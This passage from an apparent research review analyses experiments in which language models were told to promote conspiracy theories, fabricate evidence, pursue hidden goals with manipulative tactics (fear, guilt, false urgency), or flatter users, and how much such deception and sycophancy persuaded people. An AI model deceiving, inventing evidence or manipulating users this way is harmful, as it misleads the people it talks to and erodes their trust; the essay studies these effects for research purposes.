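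Gemini made false claims more than twice as often as Claude but raised belief by less. This suggests that a model's persuasiveness doesn't depend mainly on how much it lies. The comparison can't show that lying is useless, because the models differ in too many other ways. Experiments that vary only whether a model is allowed to lie are a better test.

Large changes of belief were more common after debunking than after promotion, which the averages don't show. In the first experiment, 16% of the debunking group moved at least 40 points, compared with 7% of the promotion group. Costello and colleagues looked for this difference only after they had the data, but debunking also produced more large changes in the fourth experiment. They suggest that promotion convinced many people that a theory might have some merit, while debunking led a smaller number to abandon theirs more fully. The scale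 may explain part of the difference, because people started at 55 on average, and somebody who starts at 65 can fall by 40 points but rise by only 35.

Everyone who had talked to a promoting AI then read that it might have used false information, confirmed that they understood this, and had a second conversation in which a fresh copy of GPT-4o rebutted the false claims. After this correction, belief in the first experiment fell by 19.2 points and ended 5.8 points below where it had started. With the standard GPT-4o, it fell by 15.4 points and ended 3.2 points below.

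So the new beliefs were easy to reverse, at least when a rebuttal tailored to each conversation came within minutes. People who meet a deceptive chatbot in ordinary life seldom get a correction that is so quick or so specific. The correction also combined a warning with a rebuttal, so we can't tell how much each contributed, and people who had just confirmed that they had probably heard false claims may have felt obliged to lower their rating.

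### The accuracy instruction and the model that refused

In the third experiment, the researchers told the standard GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments. Debunking worked about as well as before, but promotion raised belief by 4.6 points instead of 11.9.

With the instruction, the model complied less often, and in 14.8% of the promotion conversations it did not try to argue for the theory. It often began by presenting accurate facts and ended up arguing against the theory, and belief in the theory fell by 14.4 points in these conversations. When the model did comply, its effect was only 64% as large as the standard model's effect without the instruction.

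Costello and colleagues attribute the overall drop largely to the model's non-compliance in some conversations but, judging by their figures, weaker persuasion seems to have mattered at least as much. If the model had always complied, 64% of the original effect would have remained, a rise of about 7.6 points. On this rough calculation, weaker persuasion accounts for about 4.3 of the 7.3 points lost, and non-compliance for the other 3.

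The design also weakens the comparison, because the researchers recruited this sample separately and did not preregister the experiment. Its participants were 48 years old on average, compared with 59 in the experiment without the instruction. Age didn't reliably predict how far people's views moved, so the age difference probably doesn't explain the result. Randomly assigning participants to the two instructions within one experiment would have settled the question.

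GPT-5.2 behaved in much the same way without being told to be accurate. In the fourth experiment it was allowed to invent evidence, like the other models, but when assigned to promote the theory, it tried to do so in only 21.4% of conversations. It argued against the theory in 62.5% and declined in most of the rest. Belief in the theory fell by 14.0 points among the people in these conversations. This is a kind of truth advantage, but it comes from the model's refusal to argue for falsehoods rather than from people's ability to resist them.

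Some persuasion remained without the false claims. Even in the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims, promotion raised belief by 10.7 points in the first experiment, 11.5 in the second and 5.1 in the third. Costello and colleagues suggest that the model was *paltering*, which means using true statements to create a false impression. Fact-checking each claim separately would not catch this. For example, a chatbot blaming diesel buses for a rise in asthma could correctly report that admissions rose in the year the buses arrived, but leave out that they also rose in towns without buses.

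### Did participants reward the deception?

People who talked to the promoting AI rated it more highly than others rated the debunking AI. In the first experiment, they gave its arguments 4.11 out of 5 for strength, compared with 3.84 for the debunking AI. They also reported learning more new information (6.15 against 5.14 out of 10) and found it more collaborative (0.83 against 0.41, on a scale from −2 for adversarial to 2 for collaborative). Participants found the two about equally biased. The results were similar for the standard GPT-4o.

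Trust in generative AI rose in both groups, by 0.52 points out of 7 after promotion and by 0.37 after debunking. The difference was small (0.09 standard deviations) and only marginal in the second experiment.

The study compared an AI arguing for a mostly false conclusion with one arguing against it. Both had permission to lie, and the debunking version of GPT-4o without safeguards also made false claims, 11.8% of the time. The two positions differ in at least two ways besides their truth. For these reasons, the result doesn't show that people reward an AI for deceiving them.

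As Costello and colleagues note, the AI promoting the conspiracy theory also agreed with people who already partly believed it. That alone could explain why it seemed more collaborative. Its arguments may also have been newer to participants. Most people have heard the official account of a famous event, so an argument for a conspiracy is more likely to surprise them than an argument against it.

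If raters were rewarding deception itself, the gap in ratings might grow with the share of false claims. An analysis that pooled all four experiments found no significant sign of this. However, the ratings in that analysis are reported as higher for the debunking AI, which contradicts the paper's abstract and discussion. The labels may be swapped, but until that is clear, the pooled result deserves little weight.

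To separate deception from agreement, an experimenter needs cases in which the honest AI agrees with the listener and the deceptive one disagrees, which true theories would supply. Suppose that many residents of the town with the diesel buses half believe two rumours. The false one is that a bus maker bribed the mayor, and the true one is that the council suppressed a report on diesel fumes. An AI would be deceptive if it argued for the false rumour or against the true one, but only in the first case would it agree with the residents. Both rumours concern official misconduct, so they could also be about equally surprising.

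The invented ratings below show why the extra conditions matter.

| What the AI does | If only agreement earns higher ratings | If only deception earns higher ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Argues for the false rumour | 66 | 66 |
| Argues against the false rumour | 58 | 58 |
| Argues for the true rumour | 66 | 58 |
| Argues against the true rumour | 58 | 66 |

Costello and colleagues' experiments correspond to the top two rows, which are identical under both explanations. The true rumour tells them apart.

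An easier check would use the existing data. The promoting AI mostly disagreed with a participant who began at 30 out of 100 and mostly agreed with one who began at 70. If participants gave higher ratings to an AI that agreed with them, the promoting AI's lead should be larger among those who began above 50.

After the correction, the researchers asked participants to rate the theory a third time but did not ask them to rate the AI again. A second rating of the AI would have shown whether people still preferred it once they knew it had deceived them.

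### What participants would post

In the fourth experiment, people also wrote one social media post about their theory before the conversation and another after it, and rated how likely they would be to share each. The researchers did not ask them to publish anything. Five AI models classified each post as supporting or opposing the theory, and these classifications closely matched a human coder's.

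Debunking lowered the share of people who would probably share a post supporting the theory by 23.9 percentage points, and raised the share who would probably share one opposing it by 22.2. When promoting the theory, Claude and Grok each raised the share willing to post in support by between 8 and 9 points, which narrowly missed statistical significance, and Gemini had no clear effect. When the models did as instructed, debunking had about three times as much effect as promotion on what people would post.

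Debunking's lead was just as large among people whose private belief had not moved towards the AI's side. Some of them apparently still half believed the theory but no longer wanted to say so in public. Costello and colleagues suggest that people are more cautious about posting something that may be false because it could damage their reputation.

They also argue that a demand effect can't explain the result, because it would have raised belief and sharing alike. That rules out participants who guess the hypothesis and try to confirm it, but not participants who want to look sensible. Someone may find it easy to move a slider from 55 to 70 but embarrassing to tell university researchers that she would post about chemtrails. She might be just as embarrassed to post about them to her friends, in which case the experiment captured a real reluctance to share, but she wouldn't be embarrassed in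 front of fellow believers.

### Quiz questions with money at stake

Participants in the conspiracy experiments lost nothing if they ended up with a false belief. Schoenegger, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders*, instead paid £10 bonuses to the highest scorers on a quiz. Some of the 1,242 American participants answered its ten questions alone. Others first discussed each question with a persuader, either Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet or another participant. For each question, the persuader was randomly assigned to steer the quiz taker towards the right answer or the wrong one. The most successful human persuaders also won £10.

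Every question had two possible answers. One asked which civilisation lacked a written language, the Incan or the fictional "Shiamesh". Others were forecasts, such as whether New York would be warmer in two weeks than it was that day. Persuaders knew the correct answers to the factual questions and had data on recent trends for the forecasts.

Quiz takers chose the answer Claude argued for 88.6% of the time when it was right and 45.7% of the time when it was wrong. Most of this gap would exist without any persuasion. People who took the quiz alone got 70.2% of the answers right, so a persuader who said nothing would have seemed to succeed about 70% of the time when assigned the right answer and 30% when assigned the wrong one.

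Comparing accuracy with that of the solo quiz takers removes this head start. The table also gives each change as a share of the answers that could have changed. For instance, 29.8% of answers would have been wrong without Claude's persuasion, so its 12.2-point gain is 41% of the largest possible gain.

| Persuader | Gain when arguing for the right answer | Share of wrong answers corrected | Loss when arguing for the wrong answer | Share of right answers lost |
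|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 12.2 points | 41% | 15.1 points | 22% |
| Human participant | 7.8 points | 26% | 7.8 points | 11% |

Claude lowered accuracy when it argued for the false side by slightly more percentage points than it raised accuracy when it argued for the true side, though the difference was not significant. For human persuaders, the two effects were equal. But both Claude and the human persuaders changed about twice as large a share of the answers that could have changed when they argued for the true side.

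Neither calculation is conclusive, because the researchers didn't know what each person thought before the conversation. On a question with two answers, 70% accuracy could mean that 40% of people know the answer and the other 60% guess, half of them correctly. If the people who know never change their minds, Claude changed the minds of 41% of those who guessed wrong and about half of those who guessed right. The same data would then suggest that Claude was more persuasive when it argued for the false answer.

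These effects also depend on how hard the questions are. When Schoenegger and colleagues removed 12 questions that over 90% of solo quiz takers had answered correctly, the accuracy gain when Claude argued for right answers rose to 15.3 points, and the loss when it argued for wrong ones shrank to 10.9. Both changed because people were more likely to get the remaining questions wrong without Claude's influence.

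The first version of the paper, which described only the experiment with Claude, concluded that AI was already more persuasive than people with money at stake, whether it was telling the truth or deceiving. The paper's conclusions have since become more cautious. The evidence on truthful persuasion was never very strong, since Claude's lead over human persuaders was only 3.5 points and was not statistically significant once the easiest questions were excluded.

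The current version adds an experiment with DeepSeek v3, a model from a Chinese developer. DeepSeek beat human persuaders only when it argued for wrong answers. It raised accuracy by 8.3 points when arguing for right answers and lowered it by 17.5 points when arguing for wrong ones. The researchers now call AI's advantage conditional. They note that people did so well without help that DeepSeek may have had little room to outperform human persuaders when arguing for right answers.

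The explanation for Claude's lead has also changed. The first version of the paper emphasised that AI messages were longer and more complex. According to the current version, message length no longer explained the lead once the analysis included confident wording, such as "absolutely" and "definitely". But the experiment did not vary how confident Claude sounded, so the link between confident wording and persuasion is only a correlation.

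The quiz takers also became harder to deceive. Claude began about 13 points ahead of human persuaders, but its lead shrank by about a point with each question. Compliance fell when the AI argued for wrong answers but held steady when it argued for right ones, although participants did not see the correct answers until the end. People who had once resisted a deceptive attempt by the AI were less likely to go along with it afterwards, perhaps because they had noticed it arguing against something they knew.

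### Advisers with a track record

Jones and colleagues recorded what each person believed before the conversation. They wrote 30 two-choice questions, half about physics and the rest about probability, logic and general facts. In a trial, 90 students got 47% right on average and were 64% confident, so the questions misled many people into giving wrong answers confidently.

In each of four experiments, participants answered all 30 questions and then discussed five of them with an adviser. The first three experiments used students and an AI adviser. The fourth used paid online participants, with either an AI or another participant as the adviser. In the first four conversations, the adviser was always right, always wrong or, in some experiments, right half the time. The fifth conversation tested how much influence the adviser had gained.

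Jones and colleagues also worked out how often people would switch answers by chance. Someone who is completely certain should never switch, while someone who has no idea should switch half the time. If *c* is the person's confidence on a scale from 0 to 1, the expected rate is (1 − *c*)/2. A success rate of 50% would therefore be not far above the 40% expected for people who are 20% confident, but 20 times the 2.5% expected for people who are 95% confident.

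The figures of 67% and 21% with feedback, and 38% and 48% without it, come from the fifth conversation of the third experiment. That conversation was about the question that each participant had answered correctly with the most confidence. Every adviser argued for the wrong answer, including those that had been right four times in a row. The figures therefore show how much a good record helps a deceptive adviser, but they do not compare arguments for true and false answers. With feedback, a good record helped a great deal. Without feedback, the adviser with the bad record led by 10 points, but this difference was not significant, so the record apparently had no effect.

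These experiments also bear on whether people reward deception, because the adviser agreed with each participant in two of the first four conversations and disagreed in the other two, regardless of how accurate it was. With agreement held constant, the deceptive adviser did not get better ratings. When students saw the correct answers in the first experiment, they rated the always-wrong adviser's reliability at 2.5 out of 7 and the always-right one's at 4.1, and they found the always-wrong one less likeable. In the second experiment, where they saw no answers, the scores were 3.9 and 4.5, not a significant difference. This supports the idea that people in the conspiracy experiments were rewarding agreement, although physics puzzles are very different from conspiracy theories.

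Students who had caught the adviser being wrong could not tell whether it was mistaken or dishonest. On average, they rated the likelihood that the always-wrong adviser had made errors at 5.7 out of 7, and the likelihood that somebody had told it to mislead them at 5.9. They may therefore have given it low ratings for incompetence as much as for deception.

Flattery was correlated with success in these conversations, but the researchers did not assign it. To find out whether flattery helps, an experimenter would have to assign some advisers to flatter and others to make the same argument without flattery.

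### When the truth had an advantage

In Jones and colleagues' experiments, the truth advantage varied with the person's confidence and the form of the advice. The table shows how often people switched to the adviser's answer when it differed from their own.

| Situation | Adviser argued for the true answer | Adviser argued for the false answer | Truth advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low confidence, fifth conversation, experiment 1 | 76% | 82% | No |
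| High confidence, first conversation, experiments 1 and 2 | 84% | 57% | Yes |
| High confidence, first conversation, experiment 3, no feedback | 65% | 59% | No |
| High confidence, first four conversations, experiment 3, no feedback | 81% | 48% | Yes |
| The same, with a one-line hint instead of a conversation | 25% | 32% | No |
| High confidence, fifth conversation, experiment 4, AI adviser | 78% | 63% | Borderline |
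| High confidence, fifth conversation, experiment 4, human adviser | 65% | 33% | Yes |

The researchers preregistered the tests of the fifth conversations in experiments 1 and 4, and the other comparisons are exploratory. In the first four conversations of experiment 3, the truth of the answer was also confounded with the adviser's record, because the adviser that argued for true answers did so every time.

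Costello and colleagues recruited only people who were unsure, so their participants resembled the guessing students more than the confident ones. If confident people resist false arguments because they know something about the subject, this could explain why the conspiracy experiments found no average truth advantage. Firm sceptics might have been much harder to persuade of a conspiracy.

The results with confident people could also arise because people hold correct answers more firmly than wrong ones. On a question with two answers, an adviser who disagrees with you can be right only if you are wrong. Every comparison in the table is therefore between people who began with the wrong answer and people who began with the right one, and random assignment cannot prevent this. Arguments for the true side might appear more persuasive only because the people who heard them held their answers less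 firmly.

The one-line hints named an answer as correct without giving any reasons. If correct answers were simply harder to dislodge, hints towards the truth should also have succeeded more often than hints towards a false answer. They did not, which suggests that people need an argument to test against what they know.

The truth advantage was also clearest for human advisers, especially those arguing against their own view, who succeeded in 74% of final conversations when their assigned answer was true and 26% when it was false. Advisers arguing for their own original answer succeeded in 56% and 43%, respectively. People may be bad at defending a falsehood they don't believe. AI advisers had trouble with some wrong answers too, and before the fourth experiment the researchers dropped the six questions on which the AI had most often given in. This made human and AI advisers easier to compare,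 but it probably made the AI's truth advantage look smaller than it would have with all 30 questions.

In the quiz experiments, human persuaders raised and lowered accuracy by the same 7.8 points, but they corrected 26% of the wrong answers and spoiled only 11% of the right ones. Measured by the share of answers changed, the quiz takers also responded more to the truth. That share is closer than the change in accuracy to what Jones and colleagues report, because their success rates count only people who disagreed with the adviser, so some of the disagreement between the studies comes from using different measures.

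Confidence and measurement don't explain everything. The students in the first conversation of experiment 3 were about as confident as those in experiments 1 and 2, yet the truth had no clear advantage among those who received no feedback. The groups at that stage were small, so this could be due to chance. A better test would recruit both confident and unsure people for the same set of claims, record their answers beforehand, and give some a bare hint and others a full conversation.

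## Conversations in which the AI is allowed or forbidden to deceive

Suppose residents are randomly assigned to talk with one of two chatbots. Both argue for electric buses, but only one may invent evidence. Because they argue for the same conclusion, any systematic difference in the residents' beliefs or ratings comes from the permission to lie. Costello and colleagues' main comparisons could not isolate this effect, because their AI had the same permission whichever side it argued for.

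### What the model is told and what it does

A chatbot that is allowed to lie may not do so, perhaps because its safety training prevents it or because the real fuel bills are persuasive enough. A chatbot that is forbidden to lie may still get a figure wrong. If the two behave alike, researchers can't learn anything about the effect of lying from a null result, so they have to check the transcripts to see whether each chatbot made false claims.

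Suppose the chatbot with permission to deceive raises support for the buses by 11 points and the other raises it by 9. Fact-checkers find an invented study in 40% of the first chatbot's conversations and 15% of the other's. Permission therefore adds 2 points of support on average and makes invented studies 25 percentage points more common. If permission affects support only through invented studies, an invented study adds 2 / (0.40 − 0.15) = 8 points in the conversations where permission led to one.

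That condition is hard to meet, because either instruction may also change the tone or length of the chatbot's replies, or its willingness to argue its side. The estimated effect of the invented study would then include the effect of, say, a bolder tone.

It would be even riskier to ignore the instructions and compare conversations that contained a lie with those that did not. A resident who keeps asking for evidence may lead the chatbot to lie more and also be harder to persuade, so lying could look useless even if it helped.

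### Telling a model to manipulate

In the Google DeepMind experiments, Akbulut and colleagues measured both the model's behaviour and its effects. They gave Gemini 3 Pro a hidden goal, such as winning support for a policy or steering someone towards a riskier investment. They also told it to use specific manipulative tactics on one group of participants, and not to invent misinformation or deceive anyone in another. The comparison group read one-sided information cards.

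Manipulation is broader than deception. It includes any attempt to influence people by getting around their reasoning, and the researchers looked for eight forms of it:

- appeals to fear
- appeals to guilt
- disparaging an outside group
- casting doubt on the people and institutions around the participant
- casting doubt on the participant's own perception
- false promises
- pressure to conform
- false urgency or scarcity

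In the public policy conversations, an AI judge found at least one of these tactics in 30.3% of the model's replies when it was told to manipulate, and in 8.8% when it had the hidden goal but was forbidden to deceive. The model didn't necessarily disobey in those 8.8%, since it could make someone feel guilty without lying.

The model seems to manipulate more when it has a side to argue. With simulated participants in place of real ones, the manipulation rate was 64.5% when the model was told to manipulate, 22.3% when it argued a side without being told to manipulate, and 1.9% when it only had to help the user decide. The simulated conversations evidently exaggerate how often the model manipulates real people.

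The exact rates depend on the AI judge. It was right on 95% of the clear examples that experts had labelled, but it matched human labels on only 57% of a harder set, made up of replies that an earlier version had flagged. In a further small check, the experts' agreement with the AI judge was only slightly above chance, and their agreement with laypeople was no better than chance. People evidently disagree about where a strong argument becomes manipulation, but this disagreement is unlikely to explain the whole gap between 30.3% and 8.8%.

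The table shows how often people changed their beliefs and committed money, calculated from the published counts. A belief counts as strengthened if the person did not start out opposed to the side taken by the AI or the cards and moved at least halfway to the end of the scale. It counts as reversed if the person started out opposed and crossed the midpoint.

| Outcome | Told to manipulate | Hidden goal, deception banned | Information cards |
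|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: belief strengthened | 56% | 55% | 47% |
| Policy: belief reversed | 49% | 46% | 31% |
| Policy: donated part of a bonus | 15% | 15% | 12% |
| Finance: belief strengthened | 49% | 42% | 17% |
| Finance: belief reversed | 65% | 62% | 35% |
| Finance: invested a bonus | 62% | 60% | 52% |
| Health: belief strengthened | 59% | 50% | 58% |
| Health: belief reversed | 55% | 41% | 46% |
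| Health: gave up bonus for a trial | 11% | 10% | 10% |

The money decisions seemed real to participants, but the campaign groups, investment funds and food supplements were fictitious. The AI clearly increased the share of people who committed money only in finance, where its two versions did not differ significantly.

Akbulut and colleagues conclude that more manipulation doesn't necessarily bring more success, since they often found no significant difference between the two versions of the AI. But many of these comparisons are imprecise. For reversed beliefs about policy, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 3 percentage points in favour of the version barred from deceiving to about 10 in favour of the manipulative one.

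The manipulative version also led in all six belief comparisons, which involve different groups of people. Its lead averaged about 6 percentage points (confidence interval roughly 4 to 9). This estimate was calculated from the published counts and was not a planned test, but it suggests that the instruction to manipulate had some effect.

The manipulation may not have caused that effect. The average lead was about 12 points in health and 5 in finance, but only 2 in public policy, where the AI judge found that manipulation had more than tripled. In health, the version barred from deceiving strengthened people's beliefs less often than the cards did. The researchers suggest that the model's safeguards on medical topics may have made it repetitive and kept it close to the information it was given. The instruction to manipulate may have just made its messages livelier. The health cards were also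 unusually persuasive, perhaps because the researchers presented them as reviews from a focus group.

### Ratings of the manipulative version

The ratings show a similar pattern. Participants rated the AI before learning what the study was about, on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Rating | Policy: told to manipulate | Policy: deception banned | Finance: told to manipulate | Finance: deception banned | Health: told to manipulate | Health: deception banned |
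|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful | 4.24 | 4.25 | 4.06 | 3.90 | 3.16 | 2.71 |
| Enjoyable | 4.09 | 4.08 | 3.97 | 3.81 | 3.21 | 2.90 |
| Balanced | 3.50 | 3.70 | 3.47 | 3.56 | 2.64 | 2.48 |
| Put the user's decision first | 3.50 | 3.64 | 3.82 | 3.80 | 2.99 | 2.73 |

In the policy conversations, people found the manipulative version as helpful and enjoyable as the other version, but slightly less balanced. In finance and health, they found it more helpful. Agreement is unlikely to explain these differences. In policy, for example, 55% of people who talked to the manipulative version were not opposed to its side at the start, compared with 57% of those who talked to the other version. A livelier conversation could explain the differences, especially in health, where people also found the manipulative version less repetitive.

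Even the version forbidden to deceive scored 3.70 for balance in the policy conversations, although it was arguing for a single view. Many people apparently mistook it for a neutral adviser. Hiding its goal was a deceptive omission, and a fully honest version would have said which side it was on.

### Which tactics went with success

Akbulut and colleagues also tested whether particular tactics were correlated with success. People were less likely to change their beliefs or act as the model encouraged them to in conversations that contained appeals to fear or guilt. They were more likely to change their beliefs when the model disparaged an outside group or cast doubt on the people and institutions around them.

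These are only correlations, and the model may have used guilt only when someone resisted. The researchers also did not adjust for the number of correlations they tested, so some of the findings are likely due to chance.

### Differences between countries

Participants in India differed from those in Britain or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons. In policy and health, they were more likely to act and commit money but less likely to strengthen their beliefs. Americans and Britons differed less from each other, though Americans were more likely to strengthen their beliefs about policy and to donate.

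These comparisons combined the experimental groups, so they show how often people in each country changed their minds or paid. They don't show how much manipulation added, or that Indians are easier to manipulate. The policies also differed. Indian participants discussed questions such as farm subsidies, while British ones discussed private school taxes and high-speed rail. Testing whether manipulation works better in one country would require measuring the difference in results between the two versions of the AI in each country, ideally on the same issue.

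### Why persuasion and inaccuracy rise together

The DeepMind researchers counted tactics rather than false statements. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) checked whether the AI's statements were accurate in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*. They ran three experiments in Britain with 19 models and 707 political issues. 42,357 people took part, some more than once, so the published total is 76,977 participants.

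Participants rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100 before and after a model tried to persuade them of it. The researchers randomly assigned the model one of eight strategies, such as telling stories, appealing to moral values or providing plenty of facts and evidence. They used GPT-4o to extract 466,769 checkable claims. A version of GPT-4o with web search then scored each claim's accuracy from 0 to 100, and its scores correlated at 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers. The researchers counted claims scoring above 50 as accurate, and 81% did.

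The strategy of providing facts and evidence worked best, changing opinions by 10.6 points on average, compared with 8.3 for simply instructing the model to be persuasive. But it also made some of the most persuasive models less accurate. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o made accurate claims 62% of the time with this strategy and 78% with the others.

Different training methods had mixed effects. The table also includes a direct test in which the researchers told Meta's Llama 3.1 405B to use fabricated information.

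| Change | Effect on persuasion | Effect on share of accurate claims |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of August 2024 version | +3.5 points | −12.5 points |
| Choosing the replies predicted to persuade most (two Llama models) | +2.3 points | −2.2 points |
| Training on earlier persuasive conversations (two Llama models) | +0.3 points, not significant | +4.9 points |
| Telling Llama to fabricate, instead of only to provide information | −0.7 points, not significant | −2.5 points |

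The researchers trained a separate model to predict how much each of at least 12 possible replies would change the person's mind, and sent the one with the highest score. Selecting for persuasion made false claims slightly more common, though nobody had asked for them. In the combinations of model, strategy and training that persuaded people most, 30% of claims were inaccurate, compared with an average of 16%.

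With the information strategy, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 under the other strategies. Multiplying these figures by the accuracy rates gives a rough estimate that accurate claims rose from fewer than 8 to about 16 per conversation, and inaccurate ones from about 2 to 10. Because both increased, we can't conclude that the false claims did the persuading. People may have responded to the amount of apparent evidence.

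Hackenburg and colleagues tested this by comparing the average change in opinion across all the versions of their experiments. In simplified form, their model was:

change in opinion = *a* + *b* × (all claims) + *c* × (false claims)

Here *b* is the gain from one more true claim, and *c* is the extra gain if that claim is false. The estimate of *c* was not significantly above zero in any of the three experiments, so they gave no evidence that false claims persuaded people more than true ones.

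Lying can still be useful if *c* is zero, because a false claim then has the same effect as a true one. Someone with plenty of good evidence for electric buses would gain nothing by replacing a fact with a lie, but someone who had run out of facts could gain by inventing more. This fits Costello and colleagues' finding that instructing the model to be accurate made it much less successful at promoting conspiracy theories, for which good evidence is scarce.

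The estimate of *c* is also uncertain. Versions that made more claims tended to make more false ones, so the analysis can't separate the two effects well. The researchers controlled the number of claims only indirectly, by assigning strategies that may also have changed the model's tone or the quality of its arguments.

### The model that was told to fabricate

The instruction to fabricate should avoid these problems, since the researchers assigned it at random and compared it with the ordinary information strategy. If anything, it made Llama slightly less persuasive. The reported *p*-value implies a 95% confidence interval from a loss of about 1.7 points to a gain of about 0.3, so telling this model to fabricate would hardly have helped a propagandist.

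But the instruction increased the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points, so the experiment is much weaker evidence about the effect of lying than about the effect of the instruction. If the effect of lying is proportional to the share of false claims, a gain of 0.3 points from such a small increase implies a gain of about 1 point for every additional 10 percentage points of false claims. A model that lied in half of its claims might therefore still gain several points.

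### Different kinds of deception

Yeo, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Persuade Humans with Deception?*, tested single messages of 250 to 300 words rather than conversations. The experiment is included here because it compared each deceptive message with one that argued for the same side but relied on factual information.

The researchers analysed 3,360 arguments by four families of models and sorted the deception in them into eight categories.

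| Category | Method |
|---|---|
| Information manipulation | Inventing facts or selecting data misleadingly |
| Uncertainty exploitation | Keeping a claim vague and demanding that opponents disprove it |
| Authority misuse | Inventing credentials or misusing experts' words |
| Topic manipulation | Diverting attention from the main argument |
| Logical fallacies | Drawing conclusions that the reasons don't support |
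| Emotional manipulation | Using strong feelings to bypass judgement |
| Appeal to social norms | Relying on majority opinion or tradition |
| Manipulative framing | Using loaded words and selective emphasis |

Claude Sonnet 4 then wrote new messages on ten topics, including self-driving cars, lab-grown meat and recreational drones. The researchers chose topics on which many people had no firm view. Each of the 602 participants read messages from one category, from a mixture of three categories, or from the factual control. Five of the ten messages supported the reader's existing view and five opposed it.

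When the message opposed the reader's view, information manipulation and uncertainty exploitation changed opinions significantly more than the factual messages did. Information manipulation moved readers in the intended direction in 69.7% of these cases, uncertainty exploitation in 57.3%, authority misuse in 39.7%, and topic manipulation in 39.0%.

Lying alone does not explain the advantage. Information manipulation and authority misuse can both involve fabrication, but only information manipulation clearly outperformed the facts. Uncertainty exploitation can work without any false statements. For example, a persuader might dismiss every objection to electric buses as speculation and challenge critics to prove that the buses will fail.

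Yeo and colleagues had only about 60 people in each group and one message for each combination of category, topic and side. Their analysis allowed for differences between participants but not between messages, so a few unusually good messages could have raised the results for a whole category.

Messages also changed opinions much more when they opposed the reader's existing view, partly because readers who already agreed had less room to move on the scale.

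People who knew more about a topic were less persuaded by messages that opposed their view, particularly when those messages used information manipulation or uncertainty exploitation. General trust in AI made no significant difference.

The researchers also asked another ten people to think aloud as they read. Some changed their minds even though they doubted the evidence. One thought a statistic was absurdly high but still found the argument plausible. Another doubted the figures in a message supporting a ban on petrol cars, yet moved from strongly opposing the ban to being neutral. Ten people are too few to show how common this is, but their responses suggest that a reader may reject an invented number and still be persuaded by the argument it supports.

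These results do not necessarily conflict with those of Hackenburg and colleagues, because the two experiments made very different comparisons. In their experiment, the Llama model made many claims with or without the instruction to fabricate, and the instruction changed the claims' accuracy only slightly. Yeo and colleagues compared messages designed to deceive with messages limited to facts, so their two conditions probably differed much more. Several of their topics also concerned new or future technologies, for which strong evidence may be hard to find, so an invented figure would have fewer real ones to compete with.

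### Controlling the evidence

A researcher could combine the control of fixed messages with a live conversation by supplying the chatbots' evidence. In the bus example, the researcher would give each chatbot a list of claims to use in its argument and tell it not to add any others. Separate readers would check beforehand that the true and invented claims seemed equally plausible and interesting.

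| Version | True claims | Invented claims |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | 10 | 0 |
| Replacement | 8 | 2 |
| Addition | 10 | 2 |

Comparing the honest version with the replacement version would show whether a lie persuades people more than the fact it replaces, and comparing it with the addition version would show whether extra invented evidence helps persuade them. An experiment that only gives or withholds permission to lie mixes these two effects.

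The researcher would still have to check the transcripts, because a resident may ask a question that the list can't answer and the chatbot may invent an answer. Even so, this design would produce a larger and better-defined difference in the chatbot's behaviour than an instruction to fabricate would.

The experiment could also test whether people reward deception. All three chatbots would argue for electric buses in the same style, so neither agreement nor the number of claims could explain a higher rating for the replacement version. Adding the disclosure step would show whether any advantage remains after disclosure.

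### Opinion changes when there is no right answer

An experimenter can measure how far a chatbot moved people's opinions without knowing whether the change was an improvement. Fact-checkers can establish whether a hospital study exists, but not whether the town should buy electric buses, because that depends partly on how residents value cleaner air against lower taxes.

Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx propose using deliberative polls as a standard. In a deliberative poll, a sample of the public answers a survey, studies balanced briefing materials, discusses the issue in moderated groups, questions experts and answers the survey again. The change in average opinion is an estimate of how the public's views would change after careful discussion.

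DeliberationBench compares a model's influence on opinions with the opinion changes measured in four earlier polls by the Deliberative Democracy Lab. In a preregistered randomised experiment, 4,088 Americans discussed 65 policy proposals with six leading models. The researchers found evidence that the models substantially influenced participants' opinions.

Whether a large influence is good or bad by this standard also depends on its direction. Suppose that deliberation raises support for electric buses by 8 points and lowers support for higher parking charges by 5. A chatbot that produces the same changes matches the deliberative result, while one that lowers support for the buses by 8 points and raises support for the charges by 5 has just as much influence but in the wrong direction on both.

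Using the benchmark means assuming that deliberation improves opinions, which is plausible because participants hear several sides and have time to think. But confident speakers and whoever writes the briefing materials can influence the result. The evidence may also have changed since the poll. If the price of batteries has halved, an honest chatbot might reasonably persuade more people to support electric buses than deliberation did at the time of the poll.

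A match also doesn't show that the chatbot was honest, because the chatbot with the invented hospital study could raise support for the buses by exactly 8 points. Hewitt and colleagues' standard assesses where people's opinions end up, so a study of deception needs to combine it with fact-checking, which assesses how the chatbot changed those opinions.

Combining them would let researchers study policy questions much as they study questions with a known answer. They could randomly assign a chatbot to argue for or against the change that deliberation produced, and separately allow or forbid it to invent evidence. If permission to lie helped mainly when the chatbot argued against that change, deception would be making up for a weaker case. If it helped equally on both sides, lying would make the chatbot more persuasive even when it argued for the position that deliberation favoured.

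## Experiments on agreement, praise and group loyalty

A chatbot can win people over by agreeing with them, complimenting their reasoning, praising their town or presenting itself as a supporter of their party, all without inventing evidence. Ordinary chatbots often do several of these at once. *AI Pandering* (2026), an audit in which AI systems played users with different political outlooks, found that ChatGPT and Grok varied their agreement, validation and confidence in the facts according to the ideology a user's messages implied. An experimenter has to vary these tactics separately to find out which ones people respond to.

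### Agreeing and disagreeing chatbots

Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, ran three experiments with 3,285 people. Hedrih (2026), in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"*, describes the set-up. In the first experiment, 1,083 Americans rated their support for gun control and how certain they were of their view, talked briefly with GPT-4o, and gave both ratings again. The researchers told one version of the chatbot to validate the participant's view and another to question it. A third had no special instructions, and a fourth talked about cats and dogs. The second experiment used GPT-5 and covered abortion, immigration and universal healthcare.

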